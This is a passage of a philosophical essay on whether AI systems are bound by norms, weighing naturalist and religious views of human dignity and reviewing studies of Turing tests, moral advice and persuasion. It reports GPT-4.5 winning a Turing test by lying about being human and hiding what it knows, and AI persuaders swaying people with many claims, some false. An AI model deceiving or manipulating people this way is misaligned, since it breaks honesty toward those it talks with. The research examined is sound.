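AI differs from the earlier blows in that engineers built AlphaZero, whereas Copernicus, Darwin and Freud claimed to have discovered something about human beings or their home. A crane can lift more than any weightlifter, but we learn nothing about muscles from it. AI would be a blow of Freud's kind only if its success also showed something about human thought. Bratton suggests that it might, because engineers who trained machines on language may have accidentally discovered a general property of intelligence that would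 have worked for anyone who tried it. He raises this as a question, and answering it would require evidence about brains.

The vocabulary of wounds and grief also makes disagreement look like a symptom. Freud was not surprised that the ego refuses to believe in psychoanalysis, but a person may reject a theory because it is painful and still be right that it is false. Bratton partly guards against this by granting that each stage of grief contains some insight. He says precise criticism of earlier methods helped move the field from hand-written rules to deep learning. He also does not think the trauma makes people irrelevant or replaceable. In his view, they lose at most their rank, because they can no longer believe that intelligence peaks with them.

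### Whether an explanation lowers the worth of what it explains

Explaining something often doesn't diminish it, although all these blows rely on the assumption that it does. Antikythera's *Cybernetics* proposes that minds like ours evolve when it becomes important for animals to model other minds, for instance in hunting or finding a mate. If this is true, a nurse who notices from a patient's silence that he is frightened may be using an ability descended from one that helped animals hunt, but it is no less valuable to the patient.

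Some explanations do make what they explain less credible. If a restaurant critic praises a new bistro and readers learn that his brother owns it, they should trust the review less, because he would probably have written it whatever the food was like. Learning how his taste buds work gives them no such reason for doubt, since working taste buds help make him a good judge. An explanation is damaging when it shows that someone would have reached the same conclusion whether or not it was true. To discredit human reason in general, a naturalist would have to use reasoning to show that reasoning as a whole would reach the same conclusions whether or not they were true.

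The philosopher Edward Feser has a more ambitious objection. The Polish mathematician Koronacki, in *Artificial Intelligence and truth about us in time of confusion*, quotes him as saying that causes of the kind naturalists describe can explain why people consider an inference reasonable, but cannot establish that it "really is reasonable". That is correct, and a naturalist can agree. A naturalist can explain why a pupil writes that 7 + 5 = 12 by the causes in her brain, and still use arithmetic to explain why she is right. It is harder to say what makes it true that she was adding at all.

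### Functions, projections and second nature

Koronacki draws on Feser to develop that problem. Suppose a device has answered every sum correctly so far. Someone who watched only its physical processes could not tell whether it was adding or following a different rule that gives the same answers as addition for every number entered so far, but different answers after that. If its next answer is not the correct sum, the observer cannot tell whether the device has added wrongly or followed the other rule correctly. For a calculator, the programmer's intention determines which rule it is meant to follow. But naturalists believe that nobody programmed the brain, so Koronacki concludes that physical processes alone could never give a thought definite content.

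The American philosopher Ruth Millikan looked for the missing standard in history. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. In *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), she argued that pumping is its function because earlier hearts helped animals survive and reproduce by pumping, which is why hearts still exist. A diseased heart that cannot pump still has that function but fails to perform it. Millikan extended the idea to signals. A honeybee's dance directs other bees to nectar, and if it sends them to an empty field, it has failed by a standard that no person invented.

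The same approach suggests an answer to the puzzle about sums. Koronacki can object that past successes fit the strange rule as well as they fit addition. Millikan replies that a function depends on what explains those successes. Shopkeepers who added got their accounts right because coins do add up, and the strange rule's clause about larger numbers played no part in their success.

If norms are functions, machines can have them. A spellchecker gets its function from programmers who want to catch errors. A system that learns by trial and error might also acquire functions of its own, because training keeps the settings that worked, somewhat as natural selection kept the hearts that pumped. Its outputs could then be literally mistaken. But a heart is not responsible for its failure, and a tapeworm's hooks can work perfectly without giving the tapeworm any claim to respect. Millikan's theory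 explains how something can go wrong, but being able to go wrong is not enough to give either people or machines rank.

Larrivee takes a related idea from Thomas Aquinas to defend human distinctness. He proposes that "good" and "bad" can depend on what helps a thing continue to operate, and he places human beings at the top because their actions come from an especially rich and unified system. His standard does not clearly exclude machines. In 1952 the psychiatrist Ross Ashby described his homeostat to the Macy group. It rewired itself at random whenever its key variables left their limits and stopped when they returned. Some of those changes helped it continue to operate and others did not. Persistence is also a poor guide to worth, since bribing the police may help a protection racket persist.

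Other naturalists doubt that there are any norms to explain. The Australian philosopher J. L. Mackie argued in 1977 that moral claims purport to describe objective values and are false because no such values exist. David Hume had suggested that people project their feelings onto the world, so that cruelty looks wrong to them much as a sunset looks beautiful. Koronacki quotes the American philosopher Richard Rorty as denying that there are "any plain moral facts out there in the world". Rorty still condemned cruelty, but he did so as a member of a community that hates it, and he denied that any neutral standpoint could show the community to be right.

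If norms are an illusion, people do not answer to them either, and the human half of step 3 is false. Machines would not gain rightful authority as a result, because that is a normative idea and so would also be an illusion. The illusion theory is easier to defend for morality than for reasoning, because someone who claims that there are no good reasons to believe anything cannot offer a good reason to believe that claim. If people instead project norms, a machine's standing would depend on whether enough people came to treat it as answerable, and they could change their minds.

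John McDowell, a South African philosopher, rejected the assumption that nature contains only what scientific laws describe. In *Mind and World* (1994), he accepted Sellars's point that the space of reasons differs from the realm of scientific law, but he placed both within nature. A human child is born an animal and acquires a second nature through upbringing. At four, she shares her sweets because her father makes her. By ten, she can see that her promise to give her brother half is a reason to do so. On McDowell's view, she has learned to notice a real reason, and nothing from outside nature was needed for her to do so.

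Critics complain that McDowell describes this change without explaining how a physical creature could undergo it. He thought the demand for a deeper explanation came from the narrow picture of nature he was rejecting. That reply will not satisfy a scientist who wants to know which changes in the brain are responsible, or help an engineer who wants to know whether she has produced equivalent changes in a machine.

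McDowell's position suits the argument for human dominance better than the alternatives because it lets people belong to nature and still be bound by norms. It also rules out the easiest argument for excluding machines, that their behaviour has causes. A defender of step 3 could reply that a child is hungry, curious and attached to her parents before anyone teaches her about promises, while a language model begins its training with no such life. But the defender would still have to show that second nature can develop only from this starting point.

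### Leading by intelligence

People can also base their rank on being the most intelligent natural beings, without claiming that they differ from machines in kind. This second reading of the hierarchy is compatible with naturalism. Koronacki, drawing on the computer scientist Nils Nilsson, defines intelligence as the quality that enables an entity to function appropriately and with foresight in its environment, and he applies this definition equally to machines, animals and people.

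The rule "whatever is most intelligent ranks highest" favours people only as long as the highest human score exceeds every machine's. If a machine surpasses that score, the rule favours the machine. The rule's human supporters cannot then object that the machine is made of silicon or that people got there first, because the rule ranks by intelligence alone.

In chess, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov by 3.5 games to 2.5 in 1997. Twenty years later AlphaZero, which taught itself as AlphaGo Zero had, outplayed both people and other programs. Koronacki also mentions a program by Heron Systems that practised in four billion simulated dogfights and then beat a human pilot in an F-16 simulator in August 2020. He maintains that intelligent devices will replace people only in very specific tasks, but the list of such tasks is already long. He also describes chatbots that pass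 law exams, solve difficult mathematical problems and help scientists write programs, and he does not rule out machines with general intelligence.

One defence of human superiority is to redefine intelligence as whatever machines still do badly. Bratton mocks critics who deny that AI is intelligent because it cannot write a great opera, since most of them could not write one either and still consider themselves intelligent. A better defence is that intelligence has no single score. A person may be worse than a machine at algebra but better at calming a frightened child, and there is no formula for weighing one ability against the other. But if there is no overall score, people never had an overall lead, only leads in particular abilities, any of which they might lose.

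The political philosopher John Rawls suggested a way to avoid ranking by score. Everyone with at least a minimum capacity for moral personality is owed equal justice, just as all points inside a circle are equally inside it, however near the edge they lie. If a minimum level of intelligence worked like this, a brilliant machine would not outrank an ordinary person, and a gifted physicist would not outrank her less gifted brother. The highest-score rule allows the physicist to outrank him, which few people would accept. But a machine could also reach the minimum, and it would then have the same rank as people.

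People who compare themselves with machines in this way may feel inferior before any machine has a claim over them. Dupuy quotes the philosopher Günther Anders, who wrote in 1956 that human beings "are ashamed to have been born instead of made". The New Atlantis' *Narcissistic Depressive Technoscience* similarly describes people who seek an ideal reflection of themselves in digital intelligence and end up ashamed of being flesh and blood. Their shame makes sense only if a person's worth comes from performance.

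### Whether naturalism leaves room for dignity

Religious and humanist critics think naturalists have no better standard to offer. The French philosopher Rémi Brague argues that modern thought has lost the ability to say why it is good that human beings exist. If people have no purpose except those they invent, they become their own project, and Brague warns that such self-creation "turns into the destruction of the self by the self". He adds that man appears outdated, or at least superfluous, from the point of view of technology. Koronacki quotes Brague and agrees that philosophies of this kind cannot give human life any dignity. His chief example is Rorty, who hoped to cure people of thinking that a deep, hidden nature makes them irreducibly different from inkwells or atoms.

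Koronacki's alternative is Aristotle's ladder of living things, as Aquinas developed it. He argues that reason, which distinguishes humans from other living things, cannot be bodily. The concept of a triangle is exact and covers all triangles, but any triangle made of wood or ink, or pictured in the mind, is particular and slightly imperfect. Since nothing material is both exact and universal, he infers that the power to grasp concepts is not material either. He still holds that body and mind form a single being and that people cannot think without mental images. A computer has only physical states, which people interpret, so he concludes that it will never understand anything.

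The argument from triangles relies on a hasty inference from what a thought is about to what the thought itself is like. A thought about perfect triangles need not be a perfect object, just as a thought about an elephant need not be heavy. Koronacki's earlier puzzle about the strange rule is stronger, but a naturalist can answer it by appealing to history, as Millikan does, or to upbringing, as McDowell does. Koronacki discusses neither answer. By choosing Rorty to represent naturalism, he leaves out the naturalists who believe that norms are real.

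A naturalist can also ask how an origin outside nature would give people special dignity. Believers hold that God made stones as well as people, so being made by God cannot be the source of that dignity. Believers usually answer that only human beings bear God's image, and many explain this by the ability to reason, choose and love. Naturalists can value those abilities too, and can add that an injured child's pain is a reason to help her whether or not the universe has a purpose.

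This reply does not fully answer the critics. A believer can say that God loves each person equally, whatever their abilities, but a naturalist who bases dignity on abilities has to explain why people with unequal abilities have equal dignity. She also faces the argument from marginal cases again, because even the threshold view excludes anyone below the threshold.

Belief in a soul does not guarantee humans a unique rank either. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing considered the objection that thinking belongs to the immortal soul, which God has given to people but not to machines. He replied that this objection limits God's power, because it assumes God could not give a soul to a machine if he saw fit.

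## How far machines now resemble beings that follow norms

In the same 1950 article, Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, each trying to seem human, and the machine passes if the interrogator cannot reliably tell them apart. Machines have now passed this test, and in some experiments people prefer a machine's moral advice to an expert's. Whether these results refute step 3, the claim that machines do not answer to norms, depends on what answering to a norm involves.

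### Fitting a norm, applying it and being bound by it

Suppose a boarding house allows no music after eleven. One lodger's radio has weak batteries and cuts out every night at ten to eleven, so its silence fits the rule by accident. Another lodger has set her speaker to check the time and mute itself at eleven, so the speaker applies the rule. A third plays the guitar and is bound by the rule because he agreed to it when he moved in. If he plays at midnight, his neighbours can complain and he owes them an apology or a good excuse, whereas nobody expects an apology from the speaker.

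An observer can find out whether something applies a rule by changing one thing at a time. If a speaker applies the rule that music must stop at a certain time, it should adjust when the clocks go back, and the genre of the music should make no difference. A speaker that cut off jazz at nine and let pop run until midnight would be following some other pattern, even if it was often silent at the right time.

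Such tests cannot show whether anything is bound by the rule, because the guitarist is still bound by it when he breaks it, and the speaker can follow it perfectly for years without being bound. The evidence that the guitarist is bound comes mostly from how he can respond after a lapse. He can see that he fell short, accept the complaint and make up for it, even if he has to give something up. Brandom's notion of commitment describes this kind of responsibility, and according to step 3, machines lack it. A machine could therefore fit many norms, and apply some of them reliably, even if step 3 is true of it.

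### Passing for a person

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran 1,023 rounds of Turing's game with 126 psychology students and 158 online workers. Each interrogator messaged a person and an AI system side by side for five minutes, then chose which was human. Interrogators chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in 73% of the games that included it, more often than they chose the actual person. They chose Meta's LLaMa-3.1 56% of the time, which is not reliably different from guessing, and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time.

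Both successful models had instructions to play an introverted 19-year-old who liked video games and used slang. The instructions also told them to leave out full stops and apostrophes and not to show much knowledge of the world. When GPT-4.5 was told little more than to convince the interrogator that it was human, the share of interrogators who judged it human fell to 36%. To win, it had to break the rules of punctuation and hold back correct answers. Its behaviour fitted the looser norms of a chat between strangers, such as replying to roughly what the other person asked in roughly the right tone.

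Interrogators mostly tested the norms of casual conversation. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They did best when they wrote something bizarre or told the witness to ignore its instructions, but few tried either. In 19% of games they asked outright whether the witness was human. A person could win by telling the truth, but the model had to lie, so a high score is no evidence that it followed a norm of honesty. Jones and Bergen call the game a test of humanlikeness, not a direct test of intelligence. Their result shows that a machine's output can fit the norms of casual conversation for five minutes.

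### Passing for an ethicist

Moral advice looks like a harder test, because good advice depends on noticing what matters in a situation. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o with the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' dilemmas in the New York Times column "The Ethicist". Nine hundred people rated advice on 50 dilemmas. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, the raters judged the model's advice more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's, and their ratings for nuance did not differ significantly.

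These ratings measure how good the advice seemed, which may differ from how good it was. A year earlier, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, asked 299 American adults to rate moral evaluations by people and by GPT-4 without telling them the source. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the preference for GPT-4's evaluations to their style. The human evaluations in that experiment came from undergraduates. Style less obviously explains why the machine's advice was rated above that of Appiah, who writes for a living, but the ratings alone cannot rule it out.

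A model's moral judgements can also look closer to people's than they are. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a study in which 940 people rated 60 situations, and researchers compared the average ratings with predictions from GPT-4o and an older model. The predictions rose and fell with people's ratings but differed clearly from them in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate good actions higher than people did and bad actions lower.

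These studies suggest that a model can produce advice that fits moral norms as ordinary readers understand them, but the ratings don't show what the advice depended on.

### Whether a model's moral judgements hang together

That gap led Haas and colleagues in 2026 to distinguish moral performance, which is giving acceptable answers, from moral competence, which is giving them for the right reasons. According to *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026), they were worried about a "facsimile problem", in which a model imitates moral reasoning without any stable commitments behind it.

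One way to test for competence is to change a morally irrelevant detail. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that models' answers shifted when the options were labelled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". A model that weighed only the two cases would have given the same answers under either set of labels. Oh and Demberg concluded that earlier claims about the moral judgements of language models were untenable.

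Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, looked for transitivity, a minimal kind of order, in the models' moral choices. Someone who thinks that betraying a friend is worse than breaking a promise, and that breaking a promise is worse than jumping a queue, should also think that betraying a friend is worse than jumping a queue. Choices that lack this property cannot have come from consulting a single list of wrongs ranked from worst to least bad, because no such list would fit them.

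The researchers gave five models pairs of short stories and asked which story described the worse moral violation. Each story described a violation of one of seven moral principles, such as fairness, loyalty or physical care. The researchers grouped the stories into six bands of severity and tested each model on every band with the options in both orders, which made 12 sets per model and 60 in all. For each pair, they recorded the probability that the model's first word would pick each option.

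A set passed the lenient test if a single ranking could be found in which the model chose the higher-ranked violation in every pair with a probability of at least 50%. Of the 60 sets, 36 passed. The strict test required a probability of at least 90%, and only 8 sets passed, 6 of them from GPT-5.2. The researchers also considered whether a model switched between several rankings, as a person might in different moods. That explanation fitted 13 sets.

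Reversing the order of the options had a larger effect. In 26 of 30 comparisons, it changed the model's ranking or the way the model failed to form one. In one band, xAI's model Grok treated violations of physical care as the worst of the seven, but as the second least bad when the options were reversed.

Wasson and colleagues then averaged each model's answers, as many earlier studies had done. Four of the five models now had a clear ranking, with physical care at the top and loyalty at the bottom, similar to most people's. But for three of those models, the average ranking matched none of the twelve sets of answers it came from. Some of the agreement between machines and people in earlier research may therefore have come from averaging.

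These results do not show that language models are incapable of applying moral norms. The models answered without first reasoning step by step, which many of them can now do and which can change their conclusions. The order of options also influences people, yet they may still have moral principles. GPT-5.2 was much steadier than the other models and gave the same result in both orders for half of its bands. Passing the test would also prove little by itself, since a clerk who ranked wrongs alphabetically would be consistent without weighing them.

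Asking models to explain their choices does not settle whether they follow norms. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) examined 13 models using a scale of moral development whose highest stages, five and six, involve appeals to general principles. People are supposed to reach these stages late, if at all. Nearly all the models' explanations fell in these stages, regardless of model size, and some models gave a justification that did not match their choice. The study calls this "moral ventriloquism" and suggests that models learned the language of mature moral reasoning during training, though it presents this as an inference from correlations. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026), which varied only the framing of the prompt across identical scenarios, concludes that models need to reproduce their own reasoning consistently before anyone can meaningfully give them values.

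Current models therefore fit moral norms much better than they apply them. They seem to apply some norms in some settings, and one of the five models that Wasson and colleagues tested applied them much more consistently than the rest. Better training might close the gap, but even a perfectly consistent model could fit norms without following them, like the speaker that mutes itself at eleven.

### What a consistent machine might still lack

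A chatbot that gives the wrong train time will often apologise when the user points out the mistake. If a station clerk apologised, that would be some evidence that she accepted the standard of giving correct times and regretted falling short of it. Critics of anthropomorphism, the habit of attributing human traits to other things, think a chatbot's apology is much weaker evidence of this.

Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, use the term "linguistic pareidolia" for the impression that a text must come from a mind because it sounds as if it does, and compare this to seeing a face in a cloud. People credited even ELIZA with understanding, and more fluent programs may strengthen the impression. Everyday grammar also encourages it, since "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" gives the program the same role in the sentence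 as a person.

Researchers also describe AI systems in human terms. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, used a language model to estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit better than "it" when a paper mentioned an AI system. Among abstracts about large language models, the share with at least one sentence where "he" or "she" fit better rose from just over 40% in January 2023 to 48% in December 2024. They think the field relies too heavily on human comparisons, but they do not want researchers to abandon these comparisons, which have inspired useful methods.

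This criticism rebuts a bad argument that machines are bound by norms, but it does not show that they are not. People who wrongly attribute psychological states to some things can still be right about others, and Freire and colleagues accept that some psychological descriptions of machines may be correct.

In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, the philosopher Shannon Vallor argues more directly that machines lack something. She objects to calling AI systems "superhuman" for outperforming people on many tasks. Aeroplanes and cheetahs are faster than any runner, she points out, but nobody calls them superhuman. Superman deserves the word because he loves, grieves and doubts as people do, only more intensely, whereas she describes an AI system as feeling nothing and "dark inside". Calling it superhuman, in her view, suggests that people are only slow machines for completing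 tasks. She finds the same suggestion in OpenAI's definition of artificial general intelligence, which refers to economically valuable work, and objects that a father playing with his daughter behaves intelligently without looking for the most efficient solution to a problem.

Vallor put her objection to the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio at a conference in 2023. He asked whether she didn't think her brain was a machine, and why a silicon machine could not perform the same computations. They were partly answering different questions, because Bengio was asking about machines that people could build and Vallor was describing the ones that existed. She also accepts that the brain may turn out to perform some kind of computation, so she has not ruled out a future machine that has what today's machines lack.

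Vallor is right that a score on tasks does not measure a person, but the feelings she describes may not be necessary for being bound by a norm. A company can owe money and have to pay compensation although it feels nothing. However, the people who run it can be ashamed, lose their jobs or go to prison. If accountability always depends on somebody who can mind the consequences, Vallor has identified a condition that current machines probably do not meet.

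### Death and the force of a promise

*Time Without Death* (Liu, 2026) gives a different account of the missing condition. Human beings die and their children are born knowing nothing, so each generation has to pass on what it has. Liu argues that teaching, inheritance and much of trust and obligation exist for this reason. People learn about death from the deaths of others, as a child does at a grandparent's funeral. A machine could learn the same lesson from examples, including the language of mourning and the habit of leaving things for successors. But the child also learns that she herself will die, which gives the lesson a hold over what she does. Liu calls the part a machine could learn the "representation" of finitude, and the hold over action its "binding force".

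By Liu's standard, giving a program a lifespan does not bind it the way death binds humans, because an operator can restore the program from a saved copy. Under this test, which Liu calls resettability, an end does not bind a being in the human way if someone outside can exempt the being from it.

Liu tested parts of the theory on simple programs that learn by trial and error. These programs observed other programs die and leave something useful behind, and could then provide for a successor to their own disadvantage. Programs that could survive by being copied learned the pattern as well as those that could not, and both scored about 0.9. But the programs that could not be copied provided for a successor at a rate of about 0.95, compared with 0.05 for those that could. In another experiment, programs playing a trust game invested at a rate of about 0.95 when commitments were irreversible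 and about 0.05 when players could undo their moves. Liu concludes that an agent that can undo its actions cannot make a binding promise.

Liu tested a real language model on a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate. When players know which round is the last, each can gain by betraying the other near the end. The model showed a strong tendency to do this, with an effect of about 0.89. When Liu removed the game's name and gave the actions neutral labels, the effect fell to zero. Liu takes this as a sign that the model recognised a familiar game rather than working out the strategy. This fits the findings on moral dilemmas, where labels also had too much influence, but Liu ran the test only three times.

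The experiments with simple programs support a weaker conclusion than the theory does, because all of the programs ran on a computer that Liu could have restarted, so none had the kind of finitude the theory requires. The programs that could not escape their own end still behaved as though it mattered. Their behaviour depended on whether they could escape, and an operator's power to rescue them did not affect it. Liu also says that the missing feature is "constructible", so its absence reflects how machines are designed now.

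Not every obligation depends on mortality. An immortal who borrowed a neighbour's ladder would still have to return it. Rollback, which restores a program to an earlier state, is a more serious problem for promises, but it does not undo what the program did to other people. Rolling back a program that transferred a customer's savings to the wrong account does not return the money.

### Criteria that no machine could meet

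An essay in Aeon argues that debates of this kind repeat themselves without making progress. Enthusiasts assume that more data and computing power will close any gap between people and machines, while romantics respond to each new ability by naming something else that machines will always lack. The essay warns that if consciousness is accessible only from the inside, nobody can analyse it, let alone recreate it. It raises a similar concern about the philosopher John Searle's claim that brain states refer to the world in a way that a computer's symbols cannot.

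Vallor's "dark inside" is open to this complaint. If a machine said it was in pain, she could call the words a pattern learned from human text, and she could say the same about anything else it did. A defender can reply that people can only infer each other's pain, and that they do so partly from having similar bodies, which a computer lacks. That is a fair reason to be more doubtful about machines than about people or dogs, but it does not justify certainty, because a machine may have a feature even if the usual evidence for it is unavailable.

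Liu's standard could let people justify their control over machines by pointing to an effect of that control. A machine could meet the standard only if nobody could copy it, restore it or prevent its end, but engineers keep machines resettable partly so that people can correct them. People would therefore be maintaining the condition that disqualified machines from being bound by norms. Slave owners could often void any agreement a slave made, and this did not show that slaves were unable to make promises. The comparison shows that an operator's power over a being is poor evidence of what the being can do, though it does not show that current machines can make promises.

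A fair criterion would specify in advance what a machine must do, and people would have to be able to meet it too. The Aeon essay suggests a starting point by describing a person as someone who can choose her own goals and answer for them. To meet a criterion based on this description, a machine would have to revise a goal when given a good reason, keep a commitment after it became inconvenient, and act differently after learning from a mistake. The essay notes that language models do not continue to learn after training the way people do. A chatbot may admit an error on Monday and repeat it to another customer on Tuesday, so its apology does not commit it to anything unless its developers retrain it or give it some lasting record. This is a real shortcoming, but engineers might be able to remove it.

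By these public criteria, step 3 still looks true of the language models in these experiments. None of the results shows a machine bound by a norm, and most of the studies did not test for this.

### Directing people without being bound

A machine can influence people who are bound by norms without being bound by them itself. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters, who included four world champions and had prepared in advance for cash prizes.

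The AI's advantage seems to have come from volume. The AI systems replied almost instantly with messages of about 294 words, while the debaters took around 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants were very poor at noticing their partner's false claims.

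In another experiment, AI raised donations to Save the Children by about 21 pence for every pound that participants could give, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. The effects on donations had also disappeared.

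These results show great skill at achieving an aim that somebody else set, which is what Kant's imperatives of skill are about, but they do not show that the systems followed the norms of honest argument. Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. A debater who claims that a policy will save money is committed to that claim in Brandom's sense. Nobody could hold the AI systems to their claims, even though the systems changed people's views more than the human persuaders did.

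Machines can also direct people without giving them reasons. In *Digital Normativity*, Fourneret and Yvert (2020) use the title phrase for the ability of algorithms to set standards that people come to accept as normal. An algorithm trained on past records reproduces whatever is common in them, whether good or bad. A shop's recommendation system records what customers bought but not why, and its suggestions then affect what they buy next. When an algorithm predicts better than any expert, deciding without it can come to seem unreasonable.

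Fourneret and Yvert's main example is a judge who must decide whether to release a prisoner early, with the help of an algorithm that estimates the risk of another crime. She is free to disagree with it, but if she releases a man against its advice and he reoffends, critics will ask why she ignored a tool that they consider more objective than she is. If she follows it and the result is bad, she can at least cite its advice in her defence. Fourneret and Yvert fear that people in her position will gradually stop deciding for themselves, without being forced to, and that later generations will not notice what they have lost. They recall Étienne de La Boétie, who observed in the sixteenth century that people born into servitude willingly do what their parents had to be forced to do.

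Redaelli, in *Artificial Intelligence and Quasi-Normativity*, thinks this account gives algorithms too much credit. He argues that the efficiency of a prediction can push someone towards a decision without making the decision right. He relies on the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, who holds that an impulse or demand becomes a reason only when a person has reflected on it and approved it. Until then, Redaelli says, the demands of AI are only "quasi-normative", though they are not neutral. His example is the ultrasound scan in pregnancy. Once scans can detect serious illness, prospective parents face new choices, and even refusing a scan becomes a choice, but no scan can oblige them to end or continue the pregnancy.

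Redaelli is right to separate influence from authority, but his test does not tell machines from people. On Korsgaard's view, a neighbour's request for quiet also gives the guitarist a reason only if he endorses it on reflection, so by Redaelli's test the request would be quasi-normative too. Redaelli notes that critics fault Korsgaard for neglecting the force that another person's demand has in its own right. That force is a better way to distinguish people from machines, because if the guitarist ignores his neighbour, he wrongs her, whatever he decides on reflection, and she can complain.

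His reply also leaves the practical worry unresolved. A tired judge can approve forty risk scores in an afternoon and hardly reflect on any of them. Fourneret and Yvert want philosophers to join the teams that design such systems, and Redaelli agrees that this would help, though only in part. The judge does not wrong the algorithm by overruling a score, but if she is careless she may wrong the prisoner or the public, who can demand an explanation from her. The algorithm owes no one an explanation, even though it can shape her decisions every day.

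## Foucault's "death of man"

Every comparison between machines and people relies on some idea of what a person is. In *The Order of Things*, Foucault (1966) argued that the idea modern Europeans rely on, a figure he calls "man", appeared only around 1800 and may soon disappear. He reached this conclusion through a history of how Europeans studied living things, language and wealth, and it is easy to misunderstand without that history.

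### The rules that sciences share

Foucault begins with a passage by the Argentine writer Jorge Luis Borges about a Chinese encyclopaedia that divides animals into those belonging to the emperor, sucking pigs, stray dogs, those that have just broken the water pitcher, and so on. Each category makes sense alone, but nobody could sort animals with the list because the categories overlap. A stray dog may have just broken the pitcher, and one category, animals "included in the present classification", includes all the others. Foucault laughed at the passage and then felt uneasy, because it made him wonder what makes an ordinary classification work. Someone who says that two greyhounds are more alike than a cat and a dog is using a rule about which similarities matter, probably without ever having thought about it.

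An episteme is the set of such rules that different sciences share in a given period. It determines what scholars can treat as an object of knowledge and what they accept as a reason for believing something about it. Scientists who share an episteme can still disagree, just as two accountants who both use double-entry bookkeeping can disagree about whether a company made a profit. But accountants learn their rules from a textbook, whereas Foucault thought that naturalists, grammarians and economists followed rules that none of them had formulated. He called his search for these rules "archaeology".

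His main evidence is that within a few years around 1800, scholars in all three fields changed what they studied and how. He found an earlier break around the middle of the seventeenth century. He did not try to say what caused either break, because the usual explanations, such as the spirit of the time or changes in technology, struck him as "more magical than effective".

### Resemblances, tables and histories

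According to Foucault, Renaissance scholars knew things by their resemblances. A walnut looks like a brain inside a skull, so they recommended it for ailments of the head. They read the likeness as a sign, much as they read a word.

In what Foucault calls the classical age, which began in the mid-seventeenth century, knowing something meant representing it accurately and placing it in a table of similarities and differences. The Swedish naturalist Carl Linnaeus sorted plants by the number and arrangement of their flower parts. Grammarians explained how sentences lay out thoughts in order, and writers on wealth treated coins as signs that stood for goods.

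After 1800, scholars looked beyond the table of classification and began to study the underlying processes of life, labour and language, which had their own histories and laws. The French anatomist Georges Cuvier reasoned that a meat-eating animal needs cutting teeth, gripping claws and a gut that can digest flesh, so its visible features depend on how it stays alive. The English economist David Ricardo traced the value of goods to the labour needed to produce them. In 1816 the German linguist Franz Bopp compared the verb endings of Sanskrit with those of Greek, Latin, Persian and German, and treated them as related languages with a shared past.

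### Why classical thinkers had no place for "man"

Velázquez's painting *Las Meninas* (1656) is Foucault's model of classical knowledge. The painter stands at a large canvas with its back to the viewer. He and several others look out towards the place where the viewer is standing. A mirror on the far wall reflects the king and queen, who must be standing in that place as his models. Velázquez shows everything that goes into making a picture, including the palette, the canvas and the onlookers, but the person for whom the picture exists is missing, except as a dim reflection.

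Classical tables had the same gap, which is why Foucault claims that before the end of the eighteenth century "man did not exist". He means that classical naturalists did not treat the maker of the tables as a peculiar object whose own constitution might explain what tables can show. Foucault knew that Linnaeus classified human beings alongside apes and that philosophers of the period wrote constantly about human nature, and he mentions the eighteenth-century controversy about race himself. But naturalists included the human species in their tables as a surveyor might include her own house on a map of her village, without asking how she is able to survey. Philosophers tended to regard the body and everyday language as obstacles to clear thinking, and did not ask whether they also made thinking possible.

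### An object of knowledge and its condition

The new sciences made people into a different kind of object. Consider a baker in 1820. Her heart beats according to laws she does not know, the price of her bread depends on the labour of farmers and millers she has never met, and the grammar she uses took shape long before she was born. To understand her, a scholar has to study life, labour and language, which all existed before her and limit what she can do.

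Kant supplied the other half of the figure in his *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781). He asked what must be true of any human experience, and answered that people can perceive objects only in space and time, and can make sense of them only by using concepts such as cause. The person who represents the world, previously left outside the picture, thus became a condition of representing it at all. *The 'Death of Man'* (Han-Pile, 2010), a study of the dispute over Foucault's claim, describes this shift of attention from what people represent to the person who represents it as the birth of "man".

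Both halves concern human limits, which philosophers call finitude. Descartes understood these limits by comparison with God. He thought a finite mind could not have produced the idea of an infinite being, so God must have put it there. After Kant, philosophers could describe these limits without that comparison and treat them as what makes human knowledge possible. Human beings cannot grasp everything at once, so they have to receive information through their senses, and their kind of knowledge depends on doing so.

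### The empirico-transcendental doublet

Foucault calls man a "strange empirico-transcendental doublet". "Empirical" refers to what people learn from experience, and "transcendental", in Kant's use, to what makes experience possible. Man is thus both one of the things people study and the condition for studying anything. It is as if the spectator of the painting had stepped into the picture while still standing in front of it.

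A problem arises when someone uses one role to explain the other. Suppose a neuroscientist finds the brain cells that let people tell which of two flashes came first. That is an ordinary discovery, but suppose she adds that these cells explain why there is time in human experience at all, and so why Kant's condition holds. Her explanation describes how the cells evolved and how one fires after another, so it already places events in time and presupposes the condition she wanted to explain.

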